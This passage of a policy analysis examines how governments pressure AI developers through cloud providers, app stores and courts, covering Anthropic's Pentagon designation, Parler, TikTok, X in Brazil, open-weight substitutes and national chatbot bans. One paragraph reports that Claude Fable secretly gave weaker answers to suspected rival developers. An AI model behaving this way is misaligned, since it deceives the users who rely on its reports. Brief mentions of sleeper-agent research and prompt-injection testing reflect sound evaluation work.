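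Amazon, Google and Microsoft had a lot to lose by obeying Hegseth. Each had agreements with Anthropic worth tens of billions of dollars, whereas the military's main joint cloud contract, which the three share with Oracle, is worth at most $9 billion in total. They sell the military much else, and few contractors want the secretary as an enemy. But the department keeps its email, files and classified data on their systems. Banning all three at once would have left it with almost no large cloud provider, so it is hard to see Hegseth carrying out the threat against them.

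Smaller companies took the threat more seriously. Several law firms advised clients that defence contractors might do best to reconsider their relationship with Anthropic. According to the order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, contractors that used Claude in government work began reviewing that use, and many looked for ways to end it. A subcontractor that earns most of its income from the Pentagon and can replace Claude in a week has strong reason to comply with even a doubtful ban. The ban therefore worked best on Anthropic's customers and failed with the suppliers that could have shut the company down.

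Four trade associations, whose members include Amazon and Google, told the D.C. Circuit in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) that their members had spent weeks trying to interpret social media posts and shifting official statements, and were still unsure which of their products they had to rebuild. They warned that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. Trade associations have an interest in making such a warning sound serious, and no large supplier is known to have stopped selling to the military. Still, intermediaries can together warn that the government could lose many suppliers, which a single subcontractor cannot do.

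### Why the ban was unlawful

Judge Lin called the ban a secondary boycott, a term from labour disputes for pressure on companies that deal with the target. Section 3252, the statute Hegseth cited, lets him keep a supplier out of national security systems and out of equipment that contractors buy for those systems. It doesn't cover equipment that a contractor acquires incidentally while doing its work, and it doesn't let him tell Amazon whom it may rent servers to.

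The government conceded this, but its lawyers argued that Lin should not take the sentence literally, because Hegseth had no power to issue such an order and so could not have meant it. Lin replied that a cabinet secretary had announced a ban in unqualified terms, effective immediately, and that nobody had withdrawn it. At an earlier hearing, the government's lawyer had refused to agree to an injunction against it, saying that the department "will take action as needed". Lin reasoned that if courts ignored every order an official had no authority to give, nobody could ever challenge the most plainly unlawful ones.

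She also saw that Hegseth could enforce the ban without putting it in writing. The department has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could quietly stop awarding contracts to companies that kept dealing with Anthropic. Her ruling removes the public threat but can do little to prevent this, because a cloud provider that loses its next bid will struggle to prove why.

The government's concession makes the ruling a weaker precedent than it looks. No court has heard a serious defence of such a ban, and Congress could authorise one. In 2018 it passed a similar measure, forbidding agencies to contract with any company that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of its systems, even if the company uses it only for work unrelated to the government. A similar law naming an American developer would face constitutional objections that a foreign manufacturer could not easily raise.

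The most useful of those objections comes from *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 2024. The NRA alleged that a New York financial regulator had pressed insurers and banks to drop it because of its advocacy for gun owners, and had offered to overlook one insurer's unrelated violations if it complied. The court held that, if this was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment, because an official may not use power over a private company to punish someone else's speech. The protection depends on motive, so it would give little help to a developer whose suppliers were pressured because it had refused a contract term. Judge Katsas described Anthropic's dispute as one over such a refusal. Even a developer with a valid claim might not recover damages, since an appeals court later held that the regulator was personally immune from the NRA's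 damages claim.

### What the surviving designation reaches

The designation under section 4713, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in September, applies to what contractors use in performing certain contracts with the department. It does not bar anyone from doing business with Anthropic.

| Activity | Hegseth's ban, now set aside | Section 4713 designation, still in force |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon rents servers to Anthropic | Forbidden | Allowed |
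| A shipbuilder uses Claude on a ferry for a private customer | Forbidden | Allowed |
| A defence contractor uses Claude for its payroll | Forbidden | Unclear |
| A contractor builds Claude into software for the department | Forbidden | Forbidden if the department directs the contractor to stop |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises contractors that they may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, directly or indirectly, and report it. Whether this extends to administrative work such as payroll depends on the case. According to Steptoe, by mid-October the department had still not posted a formal exclusion order on the government's contracting website, which it must do to apply the exclusion broadly. The department has also suggested that contractors may not use Claude on certain systems even for work outside a government contract, a restriction that may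 go beyond what the statute allows.

As TechNet explains, the same 2018 law also lets a department exclude a product from all its purchases, but only after consulting an interagency security council and giving the supplier 30 days' notice. Hegseth chose the narrower power, probably because it was quicker.

The court's reasoning may matter more to intermediaries than the designation itself. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud provider that threatened to cut off service over unpaid bills would now count as a supply chain risk, because it too could "manipulate" a system the government uses. In October a group of 17 former security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, warned that the ruling lets any administration punish a company that falls out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens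 Federal AI Procurement*.

Investors seem less worried. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, while the designation was in force. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. But the shares would have been much harder to sell if the ban on commercial activity had still been a threat.

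### Parler and TikTok

Platforms depended on intermediaries too. Parler, a smaller social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, lost three of them after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google removed its app on 8 January, and Apple did so the next day. Amazon, which hosted the service, had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. It suspended Parler's account on the night of 10 January, and the service went offline. Parler sued, but a federal judge in Seattle refused to make Amazon restore it. The service returned in mid-February with another host, and Apple readmitted the app in May.

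No official ordered any of this, though some members of Congress had publicly urged Apple and Google to act. The First Amendment would have barred the government from doing what Apple, Google and Amazon did in three days, but it does not restrict private companies. The case shows what pressure on intermediaries can achieve, but not that officials can produce that result at will.

Congress deliberately used intermediaries against TikTok. In 2024 it passed a law that would ban the app unless ByteDance sold it, with fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores and hosting companies. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical total was $850 billion. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January 2025. TikTok shut down in the United States the following evening and returned within a day, after Trump promised on social media that its suppliers would not be punished. Apple and Google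 did not put the app back in their stores until mid-February, when they had written assurances from the Justice Department. Neither company had a dispute with TikTok, but they were unwilling to risk such large fines on the basis of Trump's promise alone.

### Starlink's frozen accounts

Brazil's supreme court put pressure on X through Starlink, a company that supplied nothing to X. After X closed its Brazilian office in August 2024, the court had little left to collect its fines from. Justice Moraes therefore froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts, reasoning that Musk controlled both companies and that they formed a single economic group. Starlink had about 250,000 customers in Brazil, many in remote places with no other fast connection. It called the order unlawful and offered to serve them for free if it could not collect payments.

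Starlink told the telecoms regulator that it would not block X until the court released its money, then backed down two days later. In mid-September the court had banks transfer about R$18 million to the Brazilian treasury, roughly R$11 million of it from Starlink, and unfroze the accounts. Other shareholders in SpaceX, Starlink's parent, had no part in the dispute over X and had a fair complaint. But the freeze produced money, which months of fines against X had not.

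A court could freeze a sister company's assets when an AI developer belongs to a larger group, but Anthropic and OpenAI have no sister company. SpaceX has owned xAI, and with it X and the chatbot Grok, since February 2026, so a court could now more easily justify taking Starlink's money to collect a fine over Grok. Google is exposed in most countries where people use its Gemini models, because it earns advertising revenue there.

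### Requests to Apple and Google

In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, told DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending German users' data to China or withdraw its app from Germany. DeepSeek did neither. In June she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The act requires companies to examine such reports and decide what to do, but not to agree with them. Neither company announced that it had removed the app.

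In January 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and children, US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján wrote to Apple and Google. They asked the companies to remove the X and Grok apps until Musk's company had dealt with the problem. Both apps stayed in the stores. X restricted the image tool within about a week, but by then regulators in several countries had opened investigations or blocked Grok, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

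When a government's request is backed by law, app stores usually comply. Apple removed dozens of AI apps from its Chinese store in the summer of 2023, shortly before China's rules on generative AI took effect. The cases in Beijing and Berlin differ partly because Apple could not refuse in China without risking its business there, while Kamp could only request a removal.

Removal from app stores would also hurt a frontier developer less than it hurt TikTok. People can use a chatbot in a web browser, and business customers connect their software directly to the model. Hindustan Times attributes much of Anthropic's growth to businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, none of which passes through Apple's store.

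### Whether AI developers are more exposed

Anthropic is clearly more exposed than Facebook, which runs its own data centres. The comparison with Parler is less clear, because Parler had one host and Anthropic has several.

Google accounts for about 44 per cent of the minimum spending Anthropic has promised its three main cloud providers. Treating that figure as Google's share of Anthropic's computing power is a guess, because Anthropic doesn't disclose where its models run. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers takes at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's computing, and that most of the rest goes to research and training. On these rough figures, if Google withdrew, Anthropic could in principle keep serving every customer through its other suppliers, though it would have less computing power for developing its next model. Parler, by contrast, lost all its hosting in one night. In practice,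 Anthropic would need some weeks to move the work and adapt its software to other chips.

If all its cloud providers withdrew together, Anthropic would be worse off than Parler was. Parler needed ordinary servers, which a small hosting company could supply, but no small company has hundreds of thousands of AI chips to spare. Anthropic says demand for its models already exceeds its computing power. It is fairly safe from any one supplier but in great danger from the United States government, which could in practice stop all its main suppliers because they are American.

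Anthropic is also protected because the cloud providers stand to receive at least $276 billion from it. But the same contracts make it vulnerable to a loss of customers. As Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its bills stay fixed. If the government forbade Amazon to deliver servers, Anthropic would presumably not owe for the ones it never received, but if the government frightened away Anthropic's customers, it would still owe for all the servers. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about $46 billion at an annual rate, well short of the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. The money from the stock market listing would cover the gap for a while.

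Cloud providers resisted in March, when the threat was legally weak. In June, when Lutnick's export control letter required a licence for foreign use of Fable 5, none defied it by continuing to offer the model. Revenue, lobbying and lawsuits help a developer against a threat that an intermediary expects to fail. They help much less against an order with a plausible legal basis and heavy penalties, because the intermediary then risks liability itself.

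### Intermediaries in other countries

An intermediary may be based in neither the state in the dispute nor the target company's home country. In July 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Within days Microsoft, an American company, cut off Nayara's email and other services, though neither American nor Indian law required it to. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after the cutoff. Both the EU and India could influence Microsoft because it earns a great deal in each market.

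The International Criminal Court had less to bargain with. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on its prosecutor, Karim Khan, and in May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court itself. That October the court was reportedly replacing Microsoft's office software with a German open-source alternative.

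Microsoft has also withdrawn services from part of a government's military without any state telling it to. In September 2025 it stopped supplying certain cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months. The Israeli unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere soon after the article appeared, so losing the services probably did little more than inconvenience it.

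A foreign state could use the same method on a frontier developer, but usually only inside its own borders. Regulators in Brussels could order Amazon to stop selling Claude to European customers from its Frankfurt data centres. They could not realistically get Amazon to shut off the servers in Indiana, because the American government would object and Amazon has more to lose at home.

Developers outside the United States are in the reverse position. Mistral, the French developer, runs its models on Nvidia's chips and sells them partly through Microsoft's cloud, so Washington could put pressure on both suppliers. France could protest and threaten Microsoft's business in France, much as Nayara relied on Microsoft's business interests in India. But the threat would be weak if Microsoft risked criminal penalties at home by giving in to it. Mistral would then have to move to European data centres,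 as the court in The Hague moved to European software, but those data centres would still need American chips.

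## Open-weight models as substitutes

A customer that loses access to a developer or cloud provider can keep running an open-weight model it has already downloaded. The argument is that a government or business able to run a good enough open model therefore has a better outside option than one that can only rent a closed model, so a frontier developer has to offer it better terms. Under the equal-split rule, a state's payoff from a deal rises by half of any improvement in its outside option.

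Users of a social network can't move this easily, because they go where the others are. That is partly why Brazilians switched in such numbers only when the supreme court cut them all off at once. An office that replaces Claude with an open model loses nothing if its neighbours keep using Claude.

The argument's weak point is that only the best alternative counts as an outside option, and a customer who leaves one frontier developer can usually go to another. In an invented example, the relationship is worth 100, the company's outside option is worth 20, and the state could turn to a closed rival worth 60 or an open model worth 50. Under the equal-split rule, the state gets 70 with or without the open model. The open model starts to matter if the closed rivals all insist on the same terms or one government switches them all off. The state then gets 65, compared with 40 if it had no alternative.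 On this view, an open model is mostly insurance against those two cases.

### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by how much earlier a closed model reached the same score on a set of tests. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. In May 2026 it reported that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 against 158.2 for GPT-5.5, though their uncertainty ranges overlap. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months, so the gap had not closed.

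The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finds a longer lag. Digital Watch reports its estimate for one Chinese model in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company also known as Zhipu, about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

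The choice of tests probably explains part of the disagreement. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, but not on private ones. CAISI works for a government that wants American models to be ahead, but it also reran two of the developer's own tests to check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly.

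The newest figures come from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), which uses an index that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. A closed model had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Raschka counts only models on public sale, so open models are further behind the models that developers have in their own laboratories.

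There are two separate measurements of hacking skills. One is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July. The other, from October, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Published | What it measured | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | 3 months |
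| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests | May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

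### Office work and cyber defence

Last spring's best model was usually good enough for a ministry to use for summarising letters. CAISI found the open-weight GLM-5.2 level with the American models on school mathematics and close to them on graduate-level science questions. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a skilled person less than eight hours, and that only closed models can do tasks of eight to twelve hours. These estimates overstate the models' reliability, since the underlying measure is the length of task a model completes half the time. That matters less for office work, because few clerks would hand over a day's work without checking it.

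Open models are also cheap. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming and office tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. They say nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's earlier R1.

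Cyber defence is different because the defender has an opponent. A defender whose model is half a year behind the best may miss a flaw that the attacker's model finds. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much can change in that time. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of the program, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average and the American models completed 28.5.

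The open models are still good enough to be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Kimi K3 also completed the simulated company network from beginning to end in one of ten attempts.

In a dispute with Anthropic, an open model would be a decent alternative for a tax office but a poor one for a national cyber agency. This is consistent with government agencies beginning to deploy Mythos despite the designation.

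### What switching costs

Open weights are free to download, but the buyer has to find somewhere to run them. Amazon's open model Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would almost fill the memory of a server with eight H200 chips and leave hardly any room for users' questions. A buyer would therefore need two such servers or one with newer chips. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip per hour, 16 chips cost about $420,000 a year, and the engineers to keep them running day and night would probably cost more. A defence ministry could easily afford this, but a small town would struggle to and would more likely rent the model from a cloud company. The town would then depend on an intermediary again, though a weaker one, because many companies can host the same weights.

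Someone also has to check the model. With Claude, the Pentagon and its cloud providers at least had a developer who answered their questions. An open model comes without such a developer, and the sleeper-agent experiments apply to it as much as to any other model. CAISI does part of the checking for everyone. For example, it tested whether someone could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in an email or document that the model reads. None of the published attacks worked, but specially developed attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the closed American models. The customer also has to provide the filters and monitoring that the developer of a closed model would run.

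Integration often takes the most work when switching models, and it takes about as much whether the new model is open or closed. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official says that with Claude at home he does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. He can't connect a model to his inbox or build agents with it on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and he doesn't blame the government's models for the difference. A ministry that downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi would still need all the software around it.

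How long it takes to switch models is disputed even in the best-known case. Emil Michael, who had an interest in making the change sound easy, told reporters on 10 September that the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago" and that the whole move was about 90 per cent complete. According to other accounts, Claude stayed in Maven until about the end of that month.

### Bans on DeepSeek

The strongest open models have mostly been Chinese, which makes them an awkward substitute for a government worried about dependence. By Raschka's figures, the best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so a buyer who rules out Chinese models would be nearly three months further behind.

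Many governments ban or restrict some open-weight models. The US Defense Information Systems Agency moved to block DeepSeek in January 2025, Commerce Department bureaus banned it from official devices in March, and Congress restricted it on intelligence systems that December, according to BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies*. Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have barred officials from using it, and Canada, India, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic have restricted it, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*.

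On 19 October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published an order that bars DeepSeek from all American civilian agencies and requires them to remove it. Mullin, the homeland security secretary, issued the order after a review by the interagency council. He acted under the same 2018 law that Hegseth had used to designate Anthropic, but used a slower and broader power in it. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* says he signed the order on 26 June, while BOL News gives 24 July and Cybernews 26 July. BOL News says agencies had 60 days to ask for an exception, and whichever date is right, that period ended before the order was made public.

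Most of Mullin's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which collects account holders' personal details and has its servers in China, where the state can demand data. An agency that ran the weights on its own machines would send no data to China, but the order covers that use too. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*, it also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". That could include a lot of software, since any company may build on published weights without telling anyone.

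Mullin also warned that the models themselves might contain malware. The published example was a set of flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app, which is weak evidence about the weights. There is better evidence that a model's origin can matter even when customers run it on their own servers. In November 2025 the American security firm CrowdStrike ran R1 itself and asked it for code. About 19 per cent of the programs had serious security holes. When CrowdStrike wrote in the prompt that the customer was in Tibet, the share rose to about 27 per cent. CrowdStrike thought this might be an unplanned side effect of political training, but an agency would want to know about it whatever the cause.

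The order names only one Chinese developer, DeepSeek. It does not stop American agencies from running Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, which are better models than the DeepSeek releases that alarmed officials. Its use of national security looks rather narrow because it applies to a single named company, although Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, complained that Washington was stretching the idea.

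### Who has adopted open models

Governments have mostly used open models to supplement closed ones. In September 2025 the US General Services Administration approved Meta's Llama for all federal agencies, with no price to negotiate because the model was free. That year a Swiss public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and published the weights, data and code, but its makers never presented it as a rival to the best closed models. AI Singapore, a state-backed programme, had previously based its model of South-East Asian languages on American models, but in November 2025 it chose Alibaba's Qwen instead. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced an agreement with Mistral to use its models on French infrastructure.

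An open model would have solved the Pentagon's problem with Anthropic. The supplier could not have objected to a use or withheld permission during an operation, and the department's own engineers could have removed the model's refusals. In May 2026 the department included Nvidia and the American start-up Reflection, both developers of open models, in a set of agreements for its classified networks. But in September Michael praised closed models, from OpenAI and xAI, as Claude's replacements. He said that the department's mistake had been to be "solely reliant on one model", and his remedy was to use several suppliers, whether or not their models were open. The department had little reason to choose an open model, because OpenAI and xAI had accepted its terms and had better models. If they had refused along with Anthropic, the agreements with Nvidia and Reflection would have mattered much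 more.

The choice of American open-weight models has improved since then. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* describes October releases that companies can run on their own servers, and Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December. Mistral gave Europeans another option in November by releasing the weights of its Large 4 model (PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*). Amazon is an Anthropic shareholder, yet it has given the US government a substitute for Claude that it can't take back.

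### The June suspension as a test

If open models are real substitutes, customers should have switched to them in June 2026, when Anthropic had to turn off Fable 5 for everyone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the suspension began. *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) described an opening for Chinese developers and new doubts about whether anyone could rely on American AI. A week later GLM-5.2 led the rankings of open models, according to *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026), which added that the model ran on Huawei's chips.

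A high ranking doesn't show that customers switched, and no public figures do. Most had no need to switch, because the nearest substitute for a closed American model was another one from the same company, which required no new contract and very little new code. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, programs that called Fable got an error message pointing them to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable came back after 18 days, well before a large organisation could have bought chips for GLM-5.2 and finished a security review.

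Anthropic's revenue shows no sign that many customers left after the suspension. Cloutier and colleagues put it above $65 billion a year in August, well above the second quarter's rate. They also call the two months before their article a breakout period for open models, so some customers may well have added an open model without dropping Claude. The suspension could have encouraged this, but so could the arrival of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were much better than earlier open models. The revenue figures cannot separate the two causes.

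States' reaction was mostly talk, and no government is known to have replaced Claude with an open model because of the suspension. AISI could keep testing GLM-5.2 after it lost access to Fable and Mythos, but those tests did not answer its questions about Mythos.

The events of June support the argument in one respect. Before the suspension, customers had found that Fable was giving deliberately weaker answers to people suspected of developing rival models, without telling them. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make such cases visible, though it kept the restriction. No provider can add a restriction like this to a model that a customer has already downloaded. AISI lists a base that providers can't change or withdraw among the main benefits of open weights, and that benefit would be clear to a customer who had been through both the hidden restriction and the suspension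 in one week. The July break-in at Hugging Face, the site where most people download open models, gave defenders another reason to use them. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, and Fable's filters might have hindered that work.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Open models give a state an alternative to relying on a single developer, but no order like Lutnick's can recall weights once a developer has published them. AISI points out that the developer also can no longer monitor for misuse, ban accounts or fix a weak safeguard. Users can remove an open model's refusals, but in CAISI's tests GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in the first place.

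The lag between closed and open models therefore gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, when organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws in their own systems before everybody has similar tools. AISI measures the lag at four to seven months. The June suspension took 18 days of it, roughly a tenth, from defenders outside the United States. A government that cuts off a closed model to protect the public also leaves the public less time to prepare for an open model with similar capabilities.

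States keep some power over open models because they can forbid their own officials to use them, as with DeepSeek, and put pressure on the companies that host them. Large models also need servers that are hard to hide. But Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the frontier within a year, so control over hardware works only for a while. The best time to act is before publication, when the developer can still withhold the model. Washington has so far done little at that stage. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban in the summer and decided against it, and The Next Web says that the White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly doesn't cover open ones. A review that did would apply to Amazon and Nvidia but not to the Chinese developer Moonshot, so it would leave American agencies with worse domestic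 substitutes without restricting Chinese models.

The trade-off also differs by country. The United States could order Anthropic to switch Fable off, and every good open model reduces the power this gave it. Brazil and France never had that power. Open models give them a fallback, and they lose only the hope that someone else will keep dangerous models away from criminals. That loss is real but easier to overlook.

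The fallback also depends on a few developers continuing to release their weights, and they may stop. Meta made Llama available to the US government and then, in April 2026, released its next flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed model. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but sold some of its strongest only as a hosted service. The Chinese government, which already decides how many American chips its developers may import, could tell Moonshot and Z.ai to stop publishing weights. Everyone who had downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro would still have it, but it would be three months behind the frontier and falling further behind.

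## National suspensions of chatbots compared with blocks of social platforms

Brazil and France could not have switched off Fable 5 worldwide, as Washington did in June, but any state can try to keep a chatbot from its own residents. Italy did this with ChatGPT in 2023 and DeepSeek in 2025. In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked xAI's chatbot Grok. These are the closest equivalents to Brazil's 39-day block of X, and most of them ended sooner. Chatbots may be easier to bargain over than social networks, or the states may only have asked for less.

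| Case | Legal basis | Main demand | Length | What the company did | Getting round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | EU data protection law | Explain how it uses personal data, let people object, ask users' ages | 29 days | Met the conditions for its return | Use of anti-censorship tools rose |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | EU data protection law | Explain what it collects and where it sends it | Still in force in March 2026 | Denied that EU law applied to it | Website reportedly still worked |
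| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Data protection law | Stop sending data abroad without consent | 72 days, new downloads only | Changed its privacy policy and data transfers | No need, as the website stayed open |
| Grok, Turkey, 2025 | Internet law and the law on insulting the president | Remove about 50 posts | No block of the chatbot itself | Deleted some posts | No need |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Rules for online services | Stop sexualised images of real people | 22 days | Gave written commitments | VPN |
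| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | Communications law | The same | 12 days | Confirmed new safeguards | VPN or a changed network setting |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | Cybercrime law | The same | About 5 days | Promised to disable image manipulation | No figures |
| X, Brazil, 2024 | Internet law of 2014 | Block accounts, pay fines, name a representative | 39 days | Met every demand | App update briefly restored access |

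The Turkish case hardly counts as a national suspension. In July 2025 Grok produced insults about President Erdoğan and Atatürk, the country's founder, in replies to users on X. Many news reports described the resulting court order as a ban on Grok, but according to the Turkish law professor Yaman Akdeniz, it covered about 50 posts and people in Turkey could still use the chatbot.

South Korea's measure was also mild. DeepSeek agreed with the country's privacy regulator to remove its app from Korean app stores from 15 February 2025, but existing users kept it. The regulator found that the company had been sending users' prompts to a firm affiliated with ByteDance without the users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers and rewrote its privacy policy, and the app returned on 28 April.

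### DeepSeek's refusal in Italy

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, questioned the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek in the same winter. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. People had downloaded the chatbot millions of times within days, according to the Garante (2026). The ban was still in force more than a year later, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

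DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator. In January 2026 the regulator closed an inquiry into whether the company warned users clearly enough about false answers, after DeepSeek promised better warnings. DeepSeek evidently didn't object to every Italian demand, and the one it refused would have meant accepting that European data law governed what it did in China.

### ChatGPT in Italy: the ban

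On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users. Ten days later, the Garante's president issued an urgent order under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), his complaints besides the breach included false statements that ChatGPT produced about real people and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI meant the service for people over 13.

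Brazil's regulator had to make internet providers block X, whereas OpenAI itself blocked ChatGPT in Italy, as the European Audiovisual Observatory notes, and immediately offered to cooperate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company deferred to the Italian government, though he thought it was following the privacy laws. OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April, and on 11 April the Garante set out nine measures in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*.

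OpenAI had until 30 April to carry out seven of them:

1. Publish a notice explaining how it used personal data for training, written also for people who had never used ChatGPT.
2. Let people in Italy object to its use of data about them that it had obtained elsewhere.
3. Let them have false statements about themselves corrected or, if that was technically impossible, have the data erased.
4. Show users the notice before they registered or returned.
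5. Stop citing its contract with users as the legal ground for training on their data, and rely on consent or "legitimate interest" instead.
6. Let users object to training on their own conversations.
7. Ask users in Italy their age, and turn away minors.

The other two requirements had later deadlines. OpenAI had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and submit a plan for verifying users' ages properly by 31 May.

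The Garante left OpenAI room to comply. Its third measure let OpenAI erase inaccurate data instead of correcting it, because nobody can reliably correct a single fact inside a trained model. It also let OpenAI claim legitimate interest as its legal basis, which allows a company to use data without asking permission if its interest outweighs people's rights. Most importantly, the Garante did not order OpenAI to discard the model and train another on data it could show it had collected lawfully. Such an order would have followed from the Garante's own complaint and might have kept ChatGPT out of Italy for a year or more.

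ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then, OpenAI had published more information for Europeans, whether or not they used ChatGPT, and had in some cases extended it to people outside Europe (ANSA, 2023). Some of the changes were burdensome for the public. According to ThePrint, people who objected to training had to fill in a form with detailed personal information and include prompts showing that ChatGPT had data about them. Still, the Cross-Border Data Forum's article argues that OpenAI would not have made these changes voluntarily. OpenAI made them quickly after months of inaction, which supports that view.

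David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) examined the effect of Italy's ban on ChatGPT by comparing the work that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries published on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italian internet searches and traffic data pointed to much more use of tools for evading blocks. The GitHub data cover only programmers, who are better than most people at evading a block, so they probably overstate how easily the general public coped.

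### ChatGPT in Italy: the fine

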